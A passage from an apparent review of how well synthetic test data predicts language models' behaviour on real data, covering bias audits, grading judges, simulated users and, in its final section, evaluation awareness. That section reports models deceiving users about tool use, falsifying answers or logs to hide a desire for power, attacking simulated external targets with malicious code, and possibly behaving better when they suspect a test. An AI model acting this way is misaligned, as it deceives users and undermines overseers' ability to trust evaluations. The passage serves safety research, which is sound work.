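Suppose the model gives "credible" a probability of 12% when the country is Sweden, and the mean across countries is 8% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Sweden's bias score on this sentence is then (12 − 8) / 2, or +2. The researchers averaged these scores over about 1,000 sentences for each task, then over the tasks. Across 16 open models, Sweden's overall score was +0.62 and North Korea's was −1.26.

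To check the method, Elbouanani and colleagues took real sentences from four existing datasets, replaced the original names with placeholders and calculated bias scores in the same way. They then generated matching sentences and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that the names a model favours in generated text are also the ones it favours in real text. They published results for seven models in three languages, which gives 21 correlations for each comparison:

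| Dataset | Real text | Names | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-TSC | News | Politicians | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| MAD-TSC | News | Parties | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| P-Stance | Tweets | Politicians | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| FinEntity | Financial news | Companies | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| LIAR | Fact-checked statements | News sources | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Of the 105 correlations, 87 are at least 0.80. The weaker ones are concentrated in a few models. On LIAR, for example, Aya-32B's correlation was only 0.57 in English and 0.62 in Russian. Overall, the correlations are strong evidence that the pattern of favoured names found with generated sentences also appears with real ones, especially since the two often differ greatly in style.

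However, GPT-5.1 rewrote some of the real sentences to remove other details that might influence the answer, such as gender, geography or a specific policy. That makes sense in an experiment about names, because a French minister's name wouldn't fit in a sentence about a senator's record in Texas. But the same model also wrote the generated sentences, so the rewriting may have made the two sets more alike. The comparison also can't show how much a name matters when those details are left in.

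A high correlation also doesn't show that the bias is equally large in generated and real text. If every name's score were three times as large in generated text, the correlation would still be 1. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the effect on each sentence from the bias score. Suppose the probability of "credible" ranges from 8% to 12% across countries in one sentence, and from 8% to 48% in another with the same relative spacing. The bias scores would be identical, although a company using the model would notice the second effect far more easily than the first. To show how many decisions a name would change, an auditor has to report the probabilities or the labels themselves.

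The check also covered only part of the audit. None of the real datasets compares countries, so the scores for Sweden and North Korea come only from generated sentences. The real datasets test sentiment, stance and truthfulness, while the audit includes tasks such as judging financial risk and breaches of international law. The high correlations make it more likely that those results would also hold on real data, but they don't establish it.

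### Why the wording of a template matters

Seshadri and colleagues (2022) and Selvam and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to the templates in a bias test altered the bias it measured. If rewording a sentence without changing its meaning can change the result, the result may reflect how a model responds to a particular phrase rather than how it treats people.

These findings are compatible with those of Elbouanani and colleagues. Suppose a name's bias score varies from one sentence to the next with a standard deviation of 1. The average over 10 unrelated sentences has a standard error of 1 / √10, or about 0.32, so rewriting the sentences could easily change a bias of +0.2 to −0.2. The average over 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 0.03. Using many varied sentences therefore removes most of the influence of any single wording.

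It doesn't remove patterns that the sentences share. GPT-5.1 wrote all the templates, and the researchers asked for a journalistic style, so if a model reacts to names differently in formal prose than in casual messages, the test would show only its reaction in formal prose. Elbouanani and colleagues accept that their scores remain sensitive to phrasing. The comparison with tweets is the best evidence that this sensitivity isn't severe, but one of its 21 correlations was only 0.59.

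### The same grammar in invented and published sentences

A generated test can also reveal real weaknesses but exaggerate them. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) tested models on the Chinese word "ziji", which means "self" and can refer to a person mentioned outside its own clause. It compared synthetic sentences with natural ones, mostly from literature, on five kinds of grammatical constraint.

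The five constraints ranked in the same order by average accuracy on the synthetic and natural sentences. On the easiest, which depends on whether a noun refers to a living being, the models scored 87.5% on synthetic sentences and 89.4% on natural ones. On the hardest, which involves the choice of verb, they scored 40.2% and 65.0%. A tester who used only the synthetic sentences would have known which constraint was hardest for the models but would have underestimated their accuracy on it in natural text by about 25 points.

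The natural sentences were often longer and had more distracting words, so the researchers had reason to expect lower scores on them. They suggest the scores were not lower because natural sentences are closer to the text the models learned from, or because the models had already seen the literary examples. They favour the first explanation for three older models trained on Wikipedia and other non-literary text, and the second for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had memorised the passages, its score on the natural sentences was the misleading one. Natural data are therefore not always the right standard for judging a generated test.

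Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, found the opposite with passive verbs in French and Italian. In their puzzles, called Blackbird Language Matrices, the model sees a set of sentences that follow a pattern and must choose the sentence that completes it according to rules of grammar and meaning (Samo and Merlo, *Datasets for Verb Alternations across Languages*, 2026). Models trained on puzzles made of synthetic sentences reached the highest possible performance on synthetic tests but did not reliably generalise to puzzles made of natural sentences.

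This result is partly about training. The models practised on one kind of sentence and then faced another, so their failure may show that the synthetic sentences taught them too little, not that such sentences make a bad test. To separate the two, a researcher needs to compare four cases:

| Training sentences | Synthetic test | Natural test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Performance on familiar sentences | Transfer from synthetic to natural |
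| Natural | Transfer from natural to synthetic | Performance on familiar sentences |

A synthetic test misses a model's weakness if the model gets a perfect score on it but fails the natural test. Samo and Merlo found this problem in models trained on synthetic sentences. Many current language models have also trained on generated text, so a developer can't dismiss the problem as limited to small experiments. If models trained on natural sentences do well on both tests, the synthetic test is not necessarily misleading for them, even if synthetic training is inadequate.

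Models trained on generated data can sometimes handle natural language. In *Unnatural Language Processing*, Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020) trained models to interpret generated sentences. When a person phrased a request differently, a program found the generated sentence closest in meaning and passed that to the model. In several domains, this worked as well as or better than leading models trained on natural data. The method was for systems with a limited set of tasks, so each natural request was likely to have a close generated equivalent. A request without one would be much harder to handle this way.

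When results on synthetic and natural sentences differ, it often isn't clear whether grammar, vocabulary or length is responsible. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021), a study of machine translation, added an intermediate set that could help identify the cause. The study's synthetic sentences came from ten templates and averaged 9 tokens, compared with 16 in the natural data. The intermediate sentences combined simple templates with longer phrases based on natural text. A model that handles the synthetic sentences but fails on the intermediate set probably has trouble with the richer phrases. If it fails only on fully natural sentences, their overall structure is a more likely cause.

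### Grading real students

Generated text can also hide a weakness by being too predictable. Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and they may check a judge only on model-written answers. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on both student and model-written mathematics solutions. The student set contained 224 solutions from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. For the other set, models of varying ability played the part of a student and wrote 224 solutions to the same problems. Human experts marked both sets.

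The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the same mark as the experts and how often it was off by at least two points.

| Judge | Exact mark, generated | Exact mark, students | Off by 2 or more, generated | Off by 2 or more, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
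| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work than on the generated solutions. Gemini 3 Pro made more than twice as many serious errors, a difference of about four standard errors. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of serious errors rose by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, but its rate on the generated solutions was already so high that it had less room to rise.

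People could mark the students' solutions fairly consistently. A second person marked 50 of them and gave exactly the original mark in 82% of cases, with no difference of two points or more. The generated solutions also contained mistakes. The researchers extracted 328 faulty passages from them and 278 from the students' work. One remaining difference is that the students wrote by hand. Software converted their writing to text, and although the researchers had a step for correcting conversion errors, any that remained could have confused the judges.

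Mao and colleagues argue that the students' mistakes were more varied than the generated ones. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, the beginning of a faulty passage and measured the highest probability it assigned to any token in the actual next step. This was about 0.33 for generated solutions and 0.11 for the students', so the students' reasoning was harder for the model to predict. The generated mistakes also formed tighter groups when analyzed by content. Changing the solutions' surface style did not close the gap in the judges' performance, which suggests that spelling and tone weren't the main problem.

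The researchers also examined the 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, it disagreed with the experts about how serious a mistake was, often giving partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. A school that tested the model only on generated solutions would have expected a serious error on about one student in eight, but the rate on real work was more than one in four.

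The generated solutions were still useful for comparing the judges. The judges ranked in the same order on the students' work, except that Qwen 3.5 Plus moved slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 224 solutions were too few to show whether that difference was real.

### Random tables and real questions

In *S3Eval*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2023) found even closer agreement between rankings. Their program fills tables with random numbers, dates and strings of letters, and writes queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query might select every value in one column where the number in another column is above 300. The model has to read the table and give the result, and the program can calculate the correct answer.

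Models' scores on these queries had a correlation of 0.991 with their scores on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of ordinary-language questions about tables, and Kendall's tau was 0.936. Although random strings of letters look nothing like the contents of a real table, they evidently didn't change the models' ranking much.

Although the generated test used random strings, it took the structure of its reasoning from the natural one. To match the difficulty of the two tests, Lei and colleagues used SQL queries that correspond to the questions in WikiTableQuestions. The result therefore supports replacing natural wording with a formal query, but it is weaker evidence about queries that a program generates from scratch. Models of that period also differed widely in ability, from 11.9% for the smallest LLaMA-2 to 54.8% for GPT-4 on the researchers' standard set, and two tests are more likely to rank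 models the same way when the models' abilities are far apart.

The scores also correlated strongly with general reasoning and programming benchmarks. Lei and colleagues take this as evidence that their test measures general reasoning. The correlation also means that the agreement may come from general ability and not from a particular weakness with tables. A model that is better at almost everything will usually do better on both tests, even if its mistakes on them have different causes.

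In the image experiment, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. After Taori and colleagues removed the part that ordinary accuracy predicted, the remainder had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to noise and blur. Lei and colleagues' correlation of 0.991 could also shrink after this adjustment. A researcher could check by measuring how far each model's score on long tables falls below what its general ability predicts, once with random tables and once with real ones, and then correlating the two sets of results.

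Training a model on generated examples can also weaken the agreement between its results on generated and natural data. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder-1B, a small model that previously couldn't do the task, on a million generated examples. It then did well on the tables it was trained on but substantially worse on new tables and new types of query. A tester who used the training tables would therefore have ranked it too high. Lei and colleagues suggest testing with new query templates to detect this kind of specialised training, which works as long as the developer hasn't trained the model on those templates too.

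### Twenty-seven natural conflicts

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that answer questions from retrieved company documents. They built 983 test items from 491 real queries. In 309 of these items, the retrieved documents contradict one another, and a good answer should point out the conflict. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, did so in only 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%.

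Such conflicts are rare in real logs, so Miao and colleagues created 282 of the 309. They report that these synthetic conflicts and the 27 natural ones are equally difficult on their main measures.

With so few natural cases, a failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally difficult. Suppose a model recognises 40% of the conflicts of each kind. The standard error of the difference is

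√(0.4 × 0.6 / 27 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 282) = 9.9 points

The 95% interval extends about 19 points in either direction. The model's true recognition rate could be well under 30% for natural conflicts and 40% for synthetic ones, and a test of this size would usually not detect the difference. If the true difference were 15 points, it would be statistically significant in only about one in three such tests.

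To claim equivalence, researchers should first decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the interval excludes any larger one. For a limit of 5 points, they would need about 740 conflicts of each kind, even if the observed rates were identical. Collecting more natural conflicts would not be enough, because the 282 synthetic ones alone leave an uncertainty of 5.7 points. Testing 13 models on the same 27 conflicts doesn't solve the problem either, because if those conflicts happen to be easy, they will probably be easy for most of the models.

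The natural and synthetic conflicts may also come with different instructions. Miao and colleagues found that all 13 models recognised more conflicts when the prompt explicitly explained how to handle them. If the natural items included such instructions more often than the synthetic ones, this could hide a real difference in difficulty. Comparing only items with similar instructions would be fairer, but would leave even fewer natural cases.

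The synthetic conflicts may still be realistic. Experts checked them, and models may well overlook natural contradictions often too. But we can't tell from the available comparison whether the synthetic conflicts are about as hard as natural ones or 15 points easier or harder.

### When transfer seems more likely

No study described here varied the features of a task one at a time to test which ones determine transfer, so the conclusions below are inferred from a small number of quite different experiments.

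Results seem most likely to transfer when the generated change has the same cause as the natural one. Simulated blur removes detail from an image much as a badly focused camera does, and techniques that helped with one also helped with the other. Replacing one politician's name with another is the same operation in a generated sentence as in a real one. By contrast, adding noise to a photograph of an American shop has little to do with what makes a French shop hard to recognise.

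Failures on generated data also seem more likely to appear on natural data when the natural variation is narrow enough to specify. A tester can list names or set a level of blur, but can't list every way a student might misunderstand a derivative. Language models that have to invent that variety tend to produce tidier data than people do. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared generated conversations with recordings of children and their caregivers, classrooms and adult friends. The vocabulary matched well, but the generated conversations had far fewer of the fragments and untidy constructions of real speech. In a pilot study, fine-tuning a small model on material from real dialogues brought its output closer to natural speech, so the difference can be reduced, but doing so required natural data.

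Relative results seem to transfer better than absolute ones. The order of difficulty for "ziji" was the same in synthetic and natural sentences, and the ranking of the mathematics judges was almost the same, although the scores differed by up to 30 points. Generated material was too hard in the Chinese study but too easy in the mathematics study and in Gill and colleagues' reading tests, so testers can't estimate a natural score by applying a fixed correction to the generated one.

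Finally, a model's training can break the link between its scores on generated and natural data. Training on generated tables or puzzles can raise the generated score without improving performance on natural data. Similarly, a model that has already seen paintings or novels can score higher on natural data without being more robust to anything new.

If this reasoning is right, tests of spelling mistakes should transfer well to natural data when the program uses recorded human mistakes, and less well when it replaces letters at random. Tests of dialect should be among the least reliable, because a model may be able to imitate dialect only crudely.

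## Records of real use and models that recognise artificial tests

Recorded conversations between people and a deployed model contain real misspellings, dialects and half-explained requests, as often as users produce them. But one model's recorded replies don't show how a new model will reply, and most conversations come without a correct answer to check replies against.

### From a conversation log to a test

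Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI turned ChatGPT logs into tests for its GPT-5 series:

1. Remove account details and other identifying information from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Draw user messages at random, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
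4. Have a model search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have a grading model check each reply for the listed kinds, using fixed instructions.

The grader doesn't need a correct answer, because it only decides narrower questions, such as whether the model deceived the user about its use of a tool. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and calculate

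error factor = the larger of (forecast / actual rate) and (actual rate / forecast)

A forecast of 10 flags per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 2 if the actual rate is 20, and so is a forecast of 20 if the actual rate is 10. Using the same grader for both rates makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all misbehaviour, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast could still look perfect.

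Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared replaying conversations with using OpenAI's older test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods made a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older test set did so in 7.

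The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, forecasts based on replayed conversations were more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong for those categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

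The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test environment rather than from outdated conversations. Without that difference, the largest error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Real messages can therefore give misleading results if the software around the model differs from the product's.

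Outside researchers don't have access to these logs. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute. It is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

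### What the logs leave out

A random sample seldom contains rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it, and a tester would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. OpenAI has built adversarial tests from failures it observed in long-running models, and reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Such tests can check whether a known failure persists, but they can't measure how common it is or reveal a failure nobody has seen.

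Logs also omit some people and some kinds of use. The ChatGPT sample left out business customers, programs that call the model directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Logs also miss people who have given up on the product. If an assistant often misunderstands a dialect and its speakers stop using it, the next test built from its logs will contain less of that dialect, and the model's average score may rise even though the model has not improved. Removing private information can also limit what a log can test. Without names, for example, testers can't use it to check whether a model treats people differently by name.

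The product shapes the conversations that remain, because people learn which requests work and stop making the others. The part of the conversation that the tester keeps also includes the old model's replies, although a better model might have asked a useful question two turns earlier. In the GPT-5.4 study, outdated conversations caused smaller errors than the test environment did, but the earlier model, GPT-5.2, was closely related to GPT-5.4. A model with new abilities would attract requests that the old logs don't contain.

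### Issue reports and shorter requests

A test can use natural text and still differ from real use. For example, the issue reports in SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, are real, but programmers wrote them for other programmers. A developer using an assistant might only type "export crashes on empty files, fix it".

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It cites a study of seven repair systems in which the quality of the issue report significantly affected success, and another in which models such as o3-mini could repair most issues but did worse on issues from outside SWE-bench. Either harder issues or memorised repairs could explain the second result.

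A tester can isolate the effect of wording by rewriting each report as a short request and keeping the code and hidden tests the same. But a short request may leave out even more details that the hidden tests require. A real developer would supply those details when asked, so a realistic test needs someone to play the developer.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Language models often play the user in tests of other models. In τ-bench, for example, one model plays a customer and the model under test is the agent that has to help. The simulated customer can accidentally make the test easier. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, although the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask. The benchmark therefore scores the simulated customer separately, and the most common failure it found hardly affects the agent's score.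 However, it measures only whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, and one that follows them all could still be more helpful than a real person.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. The simulated users also often rated the conversations higher than people did.

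For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. A tester who compares two agents, using a different simulator for each, could therefore mistake a difference between the simulators for a difference between the agents.

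Seshadri and colleagues also provide some evidence on dialect, which is missing from comparisons of generated and human-written test items. In their study, simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. This supports the worry that a generated test will mismeasure a model's performance for these groups, though the result comes from one kind of shopping task.

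### Training on invented replies

A better simulator might solve the problem, but gains from training one on generated data may not extend to people. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, trained two models to write replies like those people post on Reddit. One learned from 10,000 model-written replies and the other from about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and amount of computation. A model earned a higher reward the closer its reply was to the recorded one, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the content of two texts. The reward climbed steadily on the model-written replies but barely moved on the real ones.

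The model's replies varied less than the human ones. When Wu and Khatua prompted a model to comment on a post about politics and social media, its replies agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons each time. Real users also mocked the author, described their feelings or explained how Reddit's voting system distorts what people see. Qwen3-8B could predict GPT-4o-mini's replies about as well as its own, but it predicted human replies much less well. It showed the same pattern with students' mathematical mistakes in the study by Mao and colleagues.

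The model may have learned something even though its reward on real data stayed flat. If people would answer a post in ten equally likely ways, a perfect simulator would use all ten, but it would match the recorded reply only about one time in ten. If the recorded replies instead came from a model that nearly always answers a post the same way, matching them would be easy. A fairer test would compare the range of the simulator's replies with the range of real ones. Wu and Khatua limit their conclusion to their case and think a small amount of real data could help generate better synthetic data.

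### How models recognise a test

Artificial users and tasks cause a further problem if the model notices that they are artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, or by searching its written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Needham and colleagues used the first method in 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model's answer about a transcript doesn't show whether it had recognised the test while working on the task.

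Williams and colleagues used both methods on GPT-5.2. They also counted how often its reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or oversight. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming". In the table below, scheming tests check whether a model covertly works against its instructions, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score.

| Material | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
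|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

GPT-5.2 judged whether a conversation was a test largely by obvious features of its format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

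A ChatGPT conversation and a SWE-bench problem differ in subject as well as in origin. A model that called every software repair a test would also score 100% at identifying SWE-bench problems as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, separated subject from origin in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They took records of the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, had a model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks again in a simulated environment. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which was the test.

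On these ordinary tasks, the models did little better than guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task gave the models a chance to sabotage safety research, they could tell it from real use. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish test awareness caused by flaws in the environment, such as an implausible tool response, from test awareness caused by the task itself. A tester can fix the environment, but removing the suspicious task would defeat the purpose of the test. Awareness caused by the task is less of a problem if the same task also occurs in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there.

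Models can become more aware of being tested during training, even without any training on such tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined an experimental stage in the training of its o3 model, which it had studied with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. At this stage, the model was learning to solve difficult tasks and had not yet had safety training. The share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. Metagaming more broadly also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the broader rise.

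The rates at which models say they suspect a test are hard to compare across different tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment before its release. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the same model mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The rate depends on both the model and the test, so a newer model's higher rate shows a change in the model only if both rates come from the same test.

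### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in about 1.1% of them. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of real conversations. Testing would then understate the rate of misbehaviour almost ninefold. But if the model behaves the same way in both kinds of conversation, recognising tests doesn't affect the result. A tester can't tell from the recognition rate alone which of these cases applies.

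*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's own values bias its answers, began each prompt with a sentence stating that the prompt was part of an evaluation "designed to test your behavior". The models mentioned evaluation more often, and their bias fell greatly. This shows that a model's behaviour can change when it believes it is being tested, though an explicit statement is a stronger signal than most tests contain. It also suggests that the original bias wasn't a reaction to a suspected test, since the statement would then have had little effect.

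Researchers can also intervene in the model itself. Steering strengthens or weakens a pattern in a model's internal calculations, here one associated with being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Abdelnabi and Salem found in 2025 that the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour varied between models. The paper also describes an experiment in which Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's written reasoning. In another study, researchers trained a model to add type labels to its Python code only during evaluations. Steering it towards behaving as it would in deployment made it add them less often. This confirms that steering can work when researchers have trained a model to behave differently under evaluation, but it doesn't show how often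 ordinary models do so.

More awareness doesn't always come with better behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests of o3, the model had to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, and could falsify them to hide a desire for power. Over the training stage, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. In another test, on falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that stage and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model became better behaved or stopped writing such thoughts down.

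### More realistic audits

Testers can try to make artificial tests harder to recognise. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one language model acts as an auditor, playing the user and simulating the tools for the model under test. A short instruction, called a seed, describes each scenario. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them, and added more concrete detail to the seeds. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%. The two together gave a 47.3% reduction, which would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%.

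For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same in the more realistic scenarios. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic found a likely reason unrelated to test awareness. The opportunity to misbehave was hidden among everyday details, and some models missed it. Making a test more realistic can therefore also change its difficulty.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism directly. They showed a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript, repeated this with many real transcripts, and calculated

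realism win rate = pairs in which the judge took the test for the real one / all pairs

The judge failed to identify Petri's coding tests in 4.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell tests from real use. The rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), tool descriptions and code. The model under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic versions. This could mean that recognising a test hardly affects that kind of cheating. But the judge still identified the test in about two pairs out of three, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is being tested.

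Menon, working in a mentoring programme for alignment research, found that this measure depends on the order in which the transcripts are shown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the test as more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 7 to 9 points more often. Showing each pair in both orders balances out this bias. A mismatch between individual ratings and paired comparisons is harder to remove. When Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, every test had a lower average rating than every real conversation, which implies that the tests would never be chosen in a pair, yet they were chosen 28% to 45% of the time. Part of this gap may be noise, because Menon averaged the individual ratings over three attempts, while a single comparison can go either way.

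Real conversations can also seem artificial to a model. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful requests from WildChat as less realistic than ordinary programming sessions, although both were real. A perfect simulation of a dangerous situation might therefore still look like a test. According to Anthropic, later versions of Petri can run a model with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. This makes the environment more realistic but does not make the task less suspicious.

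### The newest system cards

Developers now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more verbalised awareness than in earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of one model, and their implications differ.

In the first, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff. Repeating old commands on live systems would be unsafe, so another language model simulated the tools' responses and could run commands on a reconstructed copy of the code. Williams and colleagues had found that such aids raised the realism win rate for an earlier model from 11.6% to 49.5%. For Astra, the rate was 42.6%. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, 53% fewer than the 73 flagged for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is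 unlikely to be due to chance.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. Voiced suspicion probably can't explain the fall in misbehaviour. If Astra had behaved perfectly in those 9.6% of runs only because it suspected a test, and serious misbehaviour would otherwise have been spread evenly, the number of flags would have fallen by only about a tenth. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, a difference of about 57% remained. Neither calculation accounts for suspicion that Astra didn't write down, which is a real possibility because, according to the same card, its reasoning tends to be shorter and less informative than Sol's.

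Apollo Research found much higher awareness of being tested in its own artificial scenarios, at 41.1% of samples with Astra's second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% with the highest. Astra rarely misbehaved in these scenarios, but Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because awareness was so high and testing lasted only three days.

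The AISI had the opposite difficulty, because Astra misbehaved in its test. The institute gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope.
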